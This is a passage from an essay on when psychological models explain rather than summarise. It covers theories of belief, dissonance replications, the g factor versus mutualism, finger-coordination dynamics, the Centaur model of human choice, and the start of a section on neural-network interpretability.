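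A defender of stored beliefs can answer that a sentence with no effect on Andi's thought or conduct wouldn't count as a belief on any sensible theory. Schwitzgebel would then look for the case in which the theory allows inner structure and conduct to differ most, and he expects people to judge belief by conduct in that case too. He may be right about how people use the word "belief", but people once classified whales as fish, so usage alone can't settle what a belief is.

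Schwitzgebel's other main argument is practical. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a different inner architecture, only "schmelieves" it. Anyone buying them a birthday present would want a single word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word, or should be.

### People who half believe

The dispositional view easily accommodates people who act against what they sincerely say. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, and it takes more evidence to convince her that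 a black job applicant is intelligent.

Philosophers have given four definite answers about what someone like Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say she believes in equality and only her habits conflict with it. David Hunter would say she believes the opposite of what she professes. Darrell Rowbottom would say her belief shifts with the situation, and Brie Gertler would say she holds both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel thinks none of these is quite right, because Juliet is in between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that crashes only after a print job. A careful answer to whether the computer is stable describes when it crashes, because it is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation.

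Zimmerman supports his answer with cases like Ben's. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but on each of the next two mornings he drives towards it. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant or to argue with him about the bridge. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be odd, but points out that Ben might well scold himself for thinking the bridge was open. Our reactions to Ben are mixed, as we should expect if he only partly believes the bridge is closed.

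Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends the third answer by arguing that a person's confidence may be highly sensitive to context. Geraldine, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, fits this description. When she is with a friend, she sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is sure that he does. What she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about her son is less clear. Calling her 60 per cent confident would be misleading, because she is disposed to be confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described all of these dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes.

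He also has a moral reason for counting conduct as part of belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* he argues that his approach encourages people to examine themselves, whereas Juliet could take comfort from a definition based only on what she sincerely says. This is a reason for using the word "belief" in a certain way, but it doesn't help explain why Juliet's reactions conflict with her words.

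### Beliefs in storage

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum tried to explain such cases in 2018. Like Fodor, they defend representationalism, the view that beliefs are sentence-like representations that the mind literally stores. They also think that people store beliefs in separate fragments. Their example comes from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he never used them together. Similarly, someone like Juliet may have egalitarian beliefs in one fragment, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and racist beliefs in another, which guide her quick reactions. This account adds a mechanism to Gertler's answer.

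Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions can't cause actions by themselves. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off. A dispositionalist might say that the state underlying the disposition is the cause. But nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to a given belief, and if the underlying state is psychological, it will probably turn out to be a representation. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether dispositions cause anything. He would consider identifying each person's belief with whatever state underlies it in that person, but then a theory of that state would have to provide most of the explanation.

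Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representationalists claim to know too much about the mind's architecture. He imagines Cynthia getting up to fetch a beer. She believes there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, and that there is cheap beer in the usual place. If such beliefs can differ in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. Representationalists seem to need a fact about exactly which ones made her get up, and he doubts there is one. A single complex representation, such as a mental map of the fridge, wouldn't help much, because it would contain far more than anyone could use at once, and we would still have to ask which part made her get up.

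A similar question is how many beliefs a person has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, and perhaps that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could separate stored beliefs from those worked out on the spot. Since inference takes time, people should agree faster that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. They admit that speed is only a rough guide, because retrieving an old password can be slower than making an easy inference. This test is reasonable for the planets, but it helps less with Cynthia, who might agree equally fast to dozens of descriptions of her beer.

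### The proposed laws

For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a stored representation is a belief, and not a desire or a hope, because it obeys the psychological laws of belief. They propose roughly the following:

1. People acquire beliefs automatically, even when they don't consciously endorse them.
2. Evidence against a belief produces an unpleasant state that people want to escape.
3. People change their beliefs in whatever way most easily relieves this state, which often isn't the most rational way.
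4. A belief left alone grows stronger with time.
5. A belief grows stronger still if someone keeps thinking about it.
6. The more often someone uses a belief, the more easily it comes to mind.

The fourth law rests on the "sleeper effect". Someone reads a claim in an unreliable newspaper and rejects it, but later stops connecting the claim with the newspaper, and it starts to seem true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask why a disposition would grow stronger while nobody exercises it. They have a fair point, because no stereotype would have led anyone to expect the effect.

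They also cite experiments on mental representation. Jerome Bruner and his colleagues reported in 1956 that people sort cards faster and more accurately when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked for the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions select the same 26 cards, so both groups are disposed to put the same cards in the pile. The difference makes sense if the second group's belief about the task contains a "not" that they have to work through for each card. A dispositionalist could add slowness to the stereotype for the second belief, but that would only describe the result without explaining it.

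In an experiment published in 1971, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed twelve high-school students two strings of letters and asked them to press a key if both were words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as "bread" and "butter", and 940 for unrelated pairs. The usual explanation is that one stored concept activates others connected with it, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that beliefs are built from these concepts. The effect is well established, but it is weak evidence about belief, since a person can associate bread with butter without believing anything in particular about them.

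A 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues bears more directly on belief. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the experimenters flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, people responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 didn't speed up responses to a 3. This suggests that people automatically drew the inference the sentence allows, although a learned association might also explain the result, since some associations run in only one direction. For example, people who can easily recite the alphabet forwards struggle to recite it backwards.

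### Dissonance in 1959 and 2024

The second and third laws come from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s. In 1959 he and James Carlsmith had students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Every student then rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5.

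The students who got $20 had a good excuse for lying. According to the theory, those who got $1 had little excuse, so their lie conflicted with their belief that they were decent people. They could remove the conflict by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable, so that they had hardly lied. A theory on which rewards strengthen attitudes predicts that the better-paid students would like the tasks more, but the students who got $1 gave the higher ratings.

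Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on a far larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They followed a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Some participants felt strongly that they were free to refuse, and others didn't. Feeling free should have the same effect as being paid only $1, because it takes away the excuse for writing the essay.

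| | 1959 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 students at one university, 20 in each group | 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and 19 countries |
| What they did | Told someone that a dull task was fun | Wrote an essay against their own opinion |
| What the experimenters varied | Payment of $1 or $20 | A strong or weak sense of free choice |
| Result | Average rating +1.35 for $1, −0.05 for $20, and −0.45 for students who told no lie | No significant difference between strong and weak choice |

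The 1959 result is fragile by modern standards, because each average comes from only 20 people and the experimenters discarded data from 11 others. Sleegers (2024) notes in *When Replication Fails* that the later experiment was the largest study of dissonance to date. David Vaidis, its lead author, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the team "did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change". The pattern of results stayed the same when the team varied which data they excluded and how they assessed attitudes.

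According to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024), attitudes did change more among people who wrote an essay against their own view than among people who wrote on a neutral topic. Dissonance could explain this, but so could the simpler idea that people who think up arguments for a view find some of them persuasive. The sense of choice was meant to separate these explanations, but it made no detectable difference. The 1959 result could still be correct, since nobody repeated the lie about the dull tasks. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need a general law of belief, which should cover the essay as well.

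They also cite "free choice" experiments, in which people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank them all again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a woman's settled taste puts one album fifth and another eighth, but on a careless day she ranks them sixth and seventh. She chooses the first album, and her next ranking will probably be closer to fifth and eighth. Chen and Risen found a similar pattern when people chose only after both rankings, so the choice could not have caused it. In 2021, Maya Enisman and colleagues combined the results of experiments designed to avoid this problem and still found a moderate effect, so the evidence for this part of the theory is better.

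Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite *When Prophecy Fails* to support the claim that strong believers respond to contrary evidence by believing more strongly. The 1956 book, by Festinger and two colleagues, is about a group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. In 2025, Thomas Kelly reported from newly opened archives that the group had soon broken up and its leader had recanted, contrary to what the book claimed. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, considers new archival work on the book alongside studies of military conscription and of hazing in student fraternities.

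These results matter to representationalism because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the laws to define belief. If the laws about dissonance are false, they will have to revise their account of what makes a stored representation a belief. But they could still use other laws, and the sorting experiment doesn't depend on dissonance.

### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett thought beliefs could be real even if psychologists never found stored items that matched them. He called our everyday way of predicting people the intentional stance. We treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. On his view, anyone whose behavior we can reliably predict this way has beliefs. Critics suspected this made beliefs useful fictions, and in "Real Patterns" (1991) he replied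 with an account of what makes a pattern real.

He describes pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, which show five black squares on a white background. A computer then changes some of the dots at random. Copying out such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. It can be shorter to write "five black squares" and then record the exceptions. If each dot is wrong with probability p, recording the exceptions takes at least about H(p) bits per dot on average, where

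H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Proportion of dots changed | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than copying them out, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Mentioning the squares still saves space when a quarter of the dots have been changed, so the pattern is there despite the many errors, but it saves none when half have been changed.

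Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells away, if nothing gets in its way, without working out what any cell does. No cell moves, and no part of the grid is a hidden glider that causes the visible one. Dennett thought beliefs could be real in the same sense as the glider.

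Suppose Juliet acts as an egalitarian would on 60 of 100 occasions. Describing her simply as an egalitarian saves almost none of the 100 bits needed to record her conduct, because specifying the 40 exceptions takes about 97. The description "egalitarian when she reflects, biased when she reacts at once" might have only five exceptions, which take about 29 bits to specify. This supports Schwitzgebel's advice to describe her dispositions in more detail instead of answering yes or no.

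But a tide table also captures a real pattern by this standard, and so does the short summary of the drinks machine, even though that summary failed when an engineer moved the lever. A pattern can therefore be real without explaining anything. The glider rule explains more, because it still holds when we put a glider anywhere on an empty part of the grid. Dennett's account shows that a belief can be more than a fiction, but whether the belief explains anything depends on whether the pattern still holds when someone intervenes.

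### What a deep theory of belief adds

A representationalist clearly meets the requirement of unobservable states, since the proposed laws describe how one hidden state affects another. But every generalisation that Hermia used could also be true if beliefs and desires were only patterns of disposition. A dispositionalist's difficulty is explaining why the dispositions in a pattern occur together. For example, Joe says that there is beer in the fridge, and he would be surprised to find none. If both facts are effects of some state inside him, inferring one from the other is like predicting a storm from a falling barometer, when low air pressure causes both.

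On counterfactual robustness, the two sides agree about most everyday interventions. If Joe's flatmate tells him that she drank the beer, both expect him to stop looking in the fridge. Representationalists also predict the effects of more unusual interventions, such as rewording an instruction or flashing a number. Their prediction about wording was right, but their prediction about free choice was wrong, even though the experimenters changed exactly the variable that was supposed to matter. Additional predictions like these make a theory deeper only if they are true.

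Representationalism mostly offers structural information, and some of it is easy to check. Someone who has forgotten a colleague's name may still recognise it on a list. A representationalist can say that the name is still stored but hard to retrieve, and can test this by giving hints. A dispositionalist can only record that the person recognises the name but doesn't recall it. The claim that one of a billion beer beliefs made Cynthia stand up has no comparable test, so here Schwitzgebel's complaint seems justified.

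A dispositionalist therefore can't use belief to explain new facts. If Juliet has to grade essays in a hurry, the theory of separate fragments gives a reason to expect more bias than usual. The dispositional theory is consistent with that result, but also with the opposite. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to psychologists studying the underlying architecture, so he can accept their explanation of Juliet's grading, but on his view that explanation isn't about what belief is. "Belief" would then be more like "poison" than like "cyanide", a useful word for something whose workings another theory has to describe.

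In return, Schwitzgebel can say that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge even if every law of dissonance turns out to be false. He accepts that this security could stop being worth what he gives up for it. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the particular structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

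## When does a psychological model only summarise its data?

Intelligence researchers have a similar dispute about whether a hidden structure underlies a pattern in behaviour. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whether the tests involve words, numbers or shapes. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a single quantity that varies from person to person, the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. A century later, psychologists still disagreed about whether *g* causes the test scores or only summarises them.

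### How psychologists extract the general factor

Researchers give many people the same set of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair, a number that is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. They then use a technique called factor analysis, which in its simplest form treats a person's score on test i as

xᵢ = λᵢg + uᵢ

Here the loading λᵢ measures how strongly test i depends on g, and uᵢ covers everything that affects only that test. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the u's are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. Then λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64, so the loadings of tests 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

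With three tests, the formula is easy to fit because there are three loadings and only three correlations. With four tests, there are four loadings but six correlations, so the formula may not fit. For example, it implies that r₁₂r₃₄ equals r₁₃r₂₄, because both products are λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. The theory of a common cause therefore predicts more than that the scores correlate.

A psychologist can also just take a weighted average of the scores, giving more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the rest. If sixteen tests all correlate at 0.5, the best such average accounts for 8.5/16, or about 53 per cent, of the variation in the scores. This average is a descriptive summary that can be calculated whatever produced the correlations, just as a cost-of-living index can be calculated whatever makes prices rise together.

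A common cause and an average respond differently to intervention. If g is a common cause of the test scores, raising it would raise every score in proportion to its loading, and coaching people for one test would leave their other scores unchanged. An average of the scores can be raised only by raising some of them, so coaching for one test would raise it.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), accept g as an index of the correlations but doubt that it corresponds to any one thing in people. Psychologists have proposed mental processing speed, working memory and brain size, among others, as the single cause, but none is generally accepted. The paper compares people to lakes. If lakes with clear water also tended to have more kinds of fish and plants, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. But biologists would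 not look for a "lake energy", because they know that the parts of a lake affect one another.

### Intelligence without a common cause

An older alternative to g comes from Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson, who suggested in the 1920s that each test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. This theory has trouble explaining why brain damage can impair one ability and spare others that correlate highly with it.

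In the model that van der Maas and colleagues propose, which they call mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to develop strategies for solving problems, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. They adapted the model from the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, with cooperation in place of hunting:

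dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The variable xᵢ is the level of ability i, and aᵢ is how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help from other abilities. This level depends on limits such as the size of the brain systems the ability uses. The weight Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i grow, and the sum runs over all the other abilities.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, under three sets of assumptions.

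| Limits K within a person | Help between abilities | Correlations between final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | None | About 0 |
| Correlated at 0.5, as a common cause would make them | None | About 0.5 |
| Unrelated | Every weight is 0.05 | About 0.5 |

A little algebra shows why help alone is enough. An ability stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. With sixteen abilities and every weight at 0.05, the solution is

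xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2T)/1.05

where T is the total of the person's sixteen limits. Because T affects every ability, the abilities correlate, and if the limits are independent and vary equally, the correlation works out at 0.51. T may look like g under another name. But it is only a sum, and two people can have the same total for different reasons, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a gift for languages.

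In this simple case, mutualism and a common cause with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations, so we could not tell them apart using scores from a single round of testing, however large the set. A factor analysis that finds one strong factor is therefore weak evidence of one strong cause.

The two theories do differ about development and interventions. In the mutualism model, early differences in ability and speed of growth don't affect the level a person eventually reaches. This fits a study by Nancy Bayley, who found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at eighteen. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a strong general factor in infancy would count against their model, and that the best way to refute it would be to find a measurable quantity that correlates perfectly with g.

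The equation also implies that if a training programme raised one ability's limit by 1, that ability would rise by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. Mutualism therefore predicts that training one ability will help the others, but only by about a sixth as much. An experiment would have to be large and last for years to detect such an effect.

### What schooling raises

The closest thing to an experiment of this kind is schooling, which raises scores on intelligence tests. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with districts making the change in an essentially random order. Economists compared over 100,000 young men and estimated that an extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points on average. But an IQ score combines many skills, so the gain could come from g or from only a few of those skills.

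Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to separate these possibilities with data from 1,091 people born in 1936 and living mostly around Edinburgh. Most had taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, when they were about eleven. At about seventy they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other abilities. The researchers compared three models, all of which allowed for the score at eleven. They compared them by AIC, a measure that falls as a model fits the data better and rises with each extra parameter, so lower values are better.

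| What years of schooling affect | AIC |
|---|---|
| Only g | 53,515 |
| g and two particular tests | 53,506 |
| Seven particular tests, but not g | 53,496 |

The model without any effect on g did best. In it, schooling was most strongly linked to a test of memory for stories. The model needed no link between schooling and three tests in which people had to hold numbers, letters or positions in mind. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that schooling improves particular skills, not general intelligence.

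The evidence for this is moderate. All three models fit well, and their ranking rests on fairly small differences in fit. Nobody assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, and a single test at eleven can't capture everything that made some of them stay in school longer. Ritchie and colleagues add that schooling could have raised general ability at first, with the effect fading over the next half-century. They also note that g isn't quite the same quantity across the models, because in the winning model schooling itself accounts for some of what the tests have in common.

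The result also doesn't settle whether g is a cause. If it is, schooling doesn't change it. If g is only an average, schooling raises it by raising some of the skills that are averaged, and that is all raising g could mean. The result counts slightly against mutualism, since gains in seven skills should have spilled over into the other three. But the links between those skills may be weak, or may work only in childhood.

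The common-cause theory posits an unobservable state, g, but doesn't clearly meet either of the other requirements. Nobody knows how to change g by itself to see whether every score changes with it, and the theory doesn't describe how g produces a good score on any test. Mutualism offers structure, because it divides intelligence into abilities and describes how they affect one another. But this structure is only a possible one so far, because van der Maas and colleagues chose the weights for convenience and didn't specify which abilities the x's represent.

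To test the two explanations, researchers could use a lottery to give some children several years of extra training in one ability, such as vocabulary, and test all the children on a wide range of abilities every year. If mutualism is right, the trained children's other scores should start to rise after their vocabulary does. If g is a common cause that the training doesn't affect, only vocabulary should improve.

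### Two fingers and a metronome

The model of finger coordination has almost the opposite strengths. Kaplan and Craver used it to illustrate their demand that a model's variables correspond to parts of a mechanism. Around 1980 the psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. At a slow beat people can move them in phase, like mirror images, or out of phase, so that both fingers point left and then both point right. When the metronome speeds up, people who started out of phase suddenly switch to in phase, often at about two cycles a second. They don't switch back if it slows again.

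In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this behaviour with one equation. Let φ be the relative phase, the difference between the positions of the two fingers in their cycles. It is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for out-of-phase movement. The equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers, and b/a falls as the fingers move faster. The fingers can keep up a pattern only if small disturbances die away. Near 180°, a small deviation δ changes at the rate

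dδ/dt = (a − 4b)δ

so it shrinks if 4b is greater than a and grows if 4b is less than a. Out-of-phase movement therefore becomes unstable when b/a falls to 1/4. Near 0° the corresponding rate is −(a + 4b)δ, which always makes the deviation shrink. In-phase movement is stable at every speed, and this is why slowing the metronome doesn't bring the old pattern back.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz knew about the switch before they wrote the equation, and chose a simple formula that would produce it. If the equation only reproduced the switch, it would be a summary. But it also implies that recovery from a disturbance takes a time proportional to 1/(4b − a). With a = 1, this is 0.33 when b = 1, 1 when b = 0.5 and 5 when b = 0.3. People should therefore recover more and more slowly as the switch approaches. Since their movements are never perfectly steady, the relative phase should also wander more. Kelso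 and his colleagues found the increased wandering, and in 1987 they reported that people also recovered more slowly from a brief push to one finger during the movement.

### Does the finger model explain the switch?

Philosophers disagree about what this success shows. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argue that models of this type explain behaviour, even if no one can identify the parts responsible, because they predict how a system will change and how it would have changed under other conditions. Kaplan and Craver reply that the equation relates two features of the behaviour, speed and relative phase. They think it describes precisely what needs explaining, and they compare the opposing view to the idea that a falling barometer explains a storm.

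The comparison understates the model, because pushing a finger has the effect that the equation implies, whereas pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. The equation also holds under some drastic changes. In 1990 Richard Schmidt and his colleagues had pairs of people sit side by side and each swing one leg in time with a metronome while watching the other's. When the metronome sped up, the pairs tended to switch from out-of-phase to in-phase swinging, although no nerve connected the two legs.

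Kaplan and Craver are right that the equation doesn't explain why b/a falls with speed, but Haken, Kelso and Bunz did propose an explanation. They treated each finger as an oscillator and derived the equation from how the two oscillators influence each other. In this derivation, b/a depends on how far the fingers swing. People make smaller movements when they move faster, so the ratio falls and the out-of-phase pattern breaks down.

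This proposal is more useful than the equation alone because researchers could test it by varying the size and speed of the movements separately. Lieke Peper and Peter Beek did so in 1998 and found that the smaller movements were not what destabilised the pattern. Their result contradicted the proposed mechanism behind the equation for the relative phase, but not the equation itself.

Mirror-image finger movements normally use the same muscles in both hands at the same time, so people's preference for them might come from the muscles or from how the movement looks and feels. In 2001 Franz Mechsner and his colleagues separated these explanations by having people hold one palm up and the other down, so that mirror-image movement required opposite muscles. People still tended to fall into the mirror-image pattern, which suggests that perception matters more than the muscles, at least in this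 task.

The finger model is thus more counterfactually robust than any theory of g. But it posits hardly anything hidden, since a video camera can measure the relative phase, and a and b are numbers that researchers infer from the movements. It also gives almost no structural information. It assumes that out-of-phase movement becomes less stable with speed, and uses this to explain why people switch abruptly and don't switch back. To explain the loss of stability itself, researchers would have to repeat Peper and Beek's test with other possible causes, such as delays in the nerves or in perception, by changing one of them at a fixed speed and seeing whether people switch earlier.

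### Centaur

Haken, Kelso and Bunz needed two parameters to describe one task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover a large part of experimental psychology with a model that has about 70 billion parameters. They built a collection called Psych-101 from the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote each record out in ordinary English. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists which machine the person chose on each turn and how many points it gave.

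Binz and colleagues then built Centaur by taking Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that predicts how a text will continue, and training it further to predict the choices in these records. They left the original parameters unchanged and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the rest.

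They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options gives 0.69. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with specialised models from cognitive science, each of which represents a hypothesis about how people learn or decide in a particular kind of task.

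| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No suitable model |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues also tested it on altered tasks. One replaced the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, while the training data had tasks with two or more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data. They also had Centaur complete some experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In a slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people.

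These results are better evidence of robustness than a good fit to old data, because Centaur kept its advantage when the tasks changed. But a new story or an extra slot machine is a modest change, and for logical reasoning Centaur was compared only with Llama.

### What Centaur's critics tested

Critics have tried larger changes. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. According to a news story in Science (2025), it could recall far more digits than people can and responded with superhuman speed. Most people can repeat only about seven digits, and any theory with a limited memory store implies that they will fail on a much longer list. Centaur has no such store, because the whole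 list remains in its input. Like a tide table, it can go badly wrong outside the conditions its data came from.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and prepared three altered versions of the records:

- without the instructions, but with the account of what happened on each turn
- with nothing except the person's sequence of choices
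- with the real instructions replaced by an order to answer "J" every time

Liu and Ding reasoned that if Centaur relied on understanding the task, its predictions should fail in the first two versions, and it should always answer "J" in the third. Centaur did worse in all three versions than with the original text. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the sequence of choices. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last choice or switch.

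The version with the misleading order is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the record after the order shows the person pressing other keys too. Anyone predicting that person's next choice would be right to disregard the order. The version with only the choices is stronger evidence. People may really have a habit of repeating or alternating choices that the specialised models miss. But if a model can predict so well without knowing what the choices were about, its success is poor evidence that it represents how people think about the task.

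A fairer test would give the new instructions to people as well. Researchers could tell half the participants in a slot-machine task to win as many points as possible and the other half to lose as many as possible, then check whether Centaur's predictions change in the same way as the participants' choices. Existing data can't provide this comparison because none of the participants received the altered instructions.

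### Prediction without a theory

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. Binz and colleagues have some evidence against this. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64 per cent of the time, but an artificial agent's choices only 35 per cent of the time. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same method could have produced an equally good model of the artificial agent.

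*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset as a resource but disputes the claim that the model contributes to a unified theory. In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, and they suggest examining the network's internal workings for ideas about how people process information. When the paper appeared, Binz said that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). These positions are reasonable, but the paper also claims that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words, and the results on memory for digits count against that claim.

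The philosopher Claus Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) that good predictions aren't enough for a network to give scientists an understanding of why something happened. The network must also contain an explanation that they accept, can reason with and have grounds to believe, and usually they don't know whether it does. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal states predict brain activity better than Llama's do in people performing one of the altered tasks. But this correlation doesn't show that any of these states corresponds to a state that guides people's choices. Many of them may only be labels for what has happened so far in the experiment. Centaur therefore doesn't yet meet the requirements for unobservable states or structural information, and its robustness has clear limits.

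Centaur can still help psychologists find an explanation. Binz and colleagues show this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. The best expert was right 90 per cent of the time and the worst 60 per cent. The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what the participants were doing. Its answer was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the best expert break a tie. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur. A lower AIC is better, so the rule left some of the pattern in the choices unexplained.

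Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In one of them, product A had positive ratings from the best and worst experts, and product B had positive ratings from everyone but the best. The rule favours B, but the participant chose A. In all of these cases, people had gone against the majority to side with a better expert. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting the ratings and trusting the best expert, which lowered the AIC to 71.7.

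The new mixture model predicts about as well as Centaur, and it also describes steps that a psychologist can test one at a time. It predicts that if people learned halfway through the experiment that the best expert was no better than the others, those who had been choosing products like A would start to choose products like B. If they didn't, the model would be just another summary of the choices they had already made.

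## When does an account of a neural network explain its behaviour?

Researchers can change a single step in the computation of Centaur, or of any other neural network they have a copy of, which they can't do with a human participant's decision. A network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the results of the one before. Training sets the program's parameters, which then stay fixed, while the intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. Researchers can read these numbers exactly, overwrite some of them and then run the rest of the program.

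Being able to inspect every number in a neural network doesn't by itself show how the network does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out, know every part of a network and still don't understand the whole. The states that matter are usually patterns across many activations, and the paper compares them with subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit. So a theory of a network can be about unobservable states even though all the network's numbers are observable. For example, researchers have to infer that a certain pattern stands for Texas from what the pattern does.

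### What a probe can show

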